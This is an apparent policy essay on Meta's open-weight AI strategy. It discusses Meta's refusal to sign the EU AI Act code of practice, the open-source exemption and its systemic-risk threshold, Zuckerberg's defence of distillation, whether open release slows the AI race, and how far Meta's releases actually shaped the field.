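Meta had turned down a different voluntary agreement a year earlier. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. The code covers transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond what the Act requires, and would hold back AI development in Europe.

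Meta refused to sign the code, which is more detailed than the Act, but it must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta's refusal did not deter them, probably because they had the same legal duties with or without the code and so lost little by signing.

The Act normally requires developers to write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on their model. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt, although they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. As Constantin explains, this exemption doesn't apply to models classified as carrying systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times as many.

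The limit makes sense. Outsiders can learn much of what the documentation would contain by examining an open model, so the documentation matters less, but examining a dangerous model doesn't make it safe. The Act's preamble also notes that safety measures may be harder to apply after an open release, which is a reason to require them beforehand.

Llama would have had trouble qualifying for the open-source exemption even if the exemption didn't exclude models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence is not free and open-source if it restricts use above a certain number of users, as Llama's does at 700 million. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has no such restriction. The exemption therefore helps developers of small, fully open models. If it also covered frontier models, a company in a hurry could avoid work by publishing the weights of the models that most need checking.

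### Learning from competitors' models

Zuckerberg's August essay also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. He wrote that the US should not abandon the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". But OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

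Each company's position suits its interests. The leaders' models give the answers most worth copying, and Meta has more to learn from the leaders than they have from Meta. Meta was less committed to the principle when it launched Llama, and it banned people from training other language models on Llama's output until July 2024. Zuckerberg argues that American policy should change because foreign developers face fewer restrictions on training data, and he says American open models can't lead under the present rules. He also opposed restricting access to foreign open models, saying that restrictions would leave Americans with worse AI.

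Distillation could push a leading developer to release its next model sooner. If competitors can copy much of a new model's ability in two months instead of six, its developer has less time to earn money from it and needs a successor earlier. This wouldn't directly shorten the safety tests before a model's release, because competitors can't collect its answers until they have access to it. Easier distillation would also make it more tempting for the developer to keep its best model for internal use, which Zuckerberg calls the most dangerous outcome.

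### Could open release slow the race?

Open release might also reduce the pressure to hurry. A hospital or university that can adapt Llama doesn't need to train a large model of its own, which avoids a lot of duplicate work. Free models push down prices, so the leading developers have less money to spend on their next models. And if everyone can have a nearly equal model within a few months, coming first is worth less. People who fear that one company will control AI may also feel less need to race against it.

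Sharing Llama saves duplicate work, but this probably does little to slow the race, because most organisations that adapt Llama were never going to build a frontier model and the leading labs train their own anyway. Lower prices could slow the race, but they could also speed it up, because a company that earns little from an ordinary model has more reason to rush out an exceptional one.

A better argument is that open release makes the prize for winning smaller. In the simplest version of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, doubling the number of teams and halving the enmity between them would not change the level of safety they choose. So if open release brings in more competitors but makes each of them mind losing less, the two effects could cancel out. Nobody has measured either effect for Llama.

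Open release can reduce the reward for getting ahead only if the leader's advantage is temporary, as it is when companies compete for customers. In his essay, Zuckerberg considers a worse possibility, in which a self-improving AI becomes so efficient that it commands more intelligence than everyone else combined. A lab that expected to build such a system would not slow down because older models were free. Meta has also kept its own best model closed.

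### What would have happened without Meta?

Meta's published weights probably made the most difference in 2023, when there were few good alternatives. Without LLaMA and Llama 2, researchers would have had weaker models to work with, and DeepSeek and Alibaba might have needed more time to settle on a design. But other companies were already working on open models, so my guess is that Meta brought the field forward by months rather than years.

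By early 2025, developers no longer needed Llama because DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing strong models. In January, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and that August OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss. The timing suggests that DeepSeek influenced Altman more than Meta did, though Llama had already helped make open release normal.

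Meta's weights add even less pressure in 2026. eWeek reported in August that open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were putting increasing pressure on American AI companies. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had scored six points higher than Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 on Artificial Analysis' index. American labs would have faced competition from Kimi, a free model, whether or not Meta published Muse Spark Open.

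A coordinated slowdown would have been difficult even if Zuckerberg had not refused. ABC News lists global competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles, and Chinese developers would have to agree to any worldwide limit. Meta's refusal matters most for a smaller agreement among American labs, because the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said they supported a slower pace.
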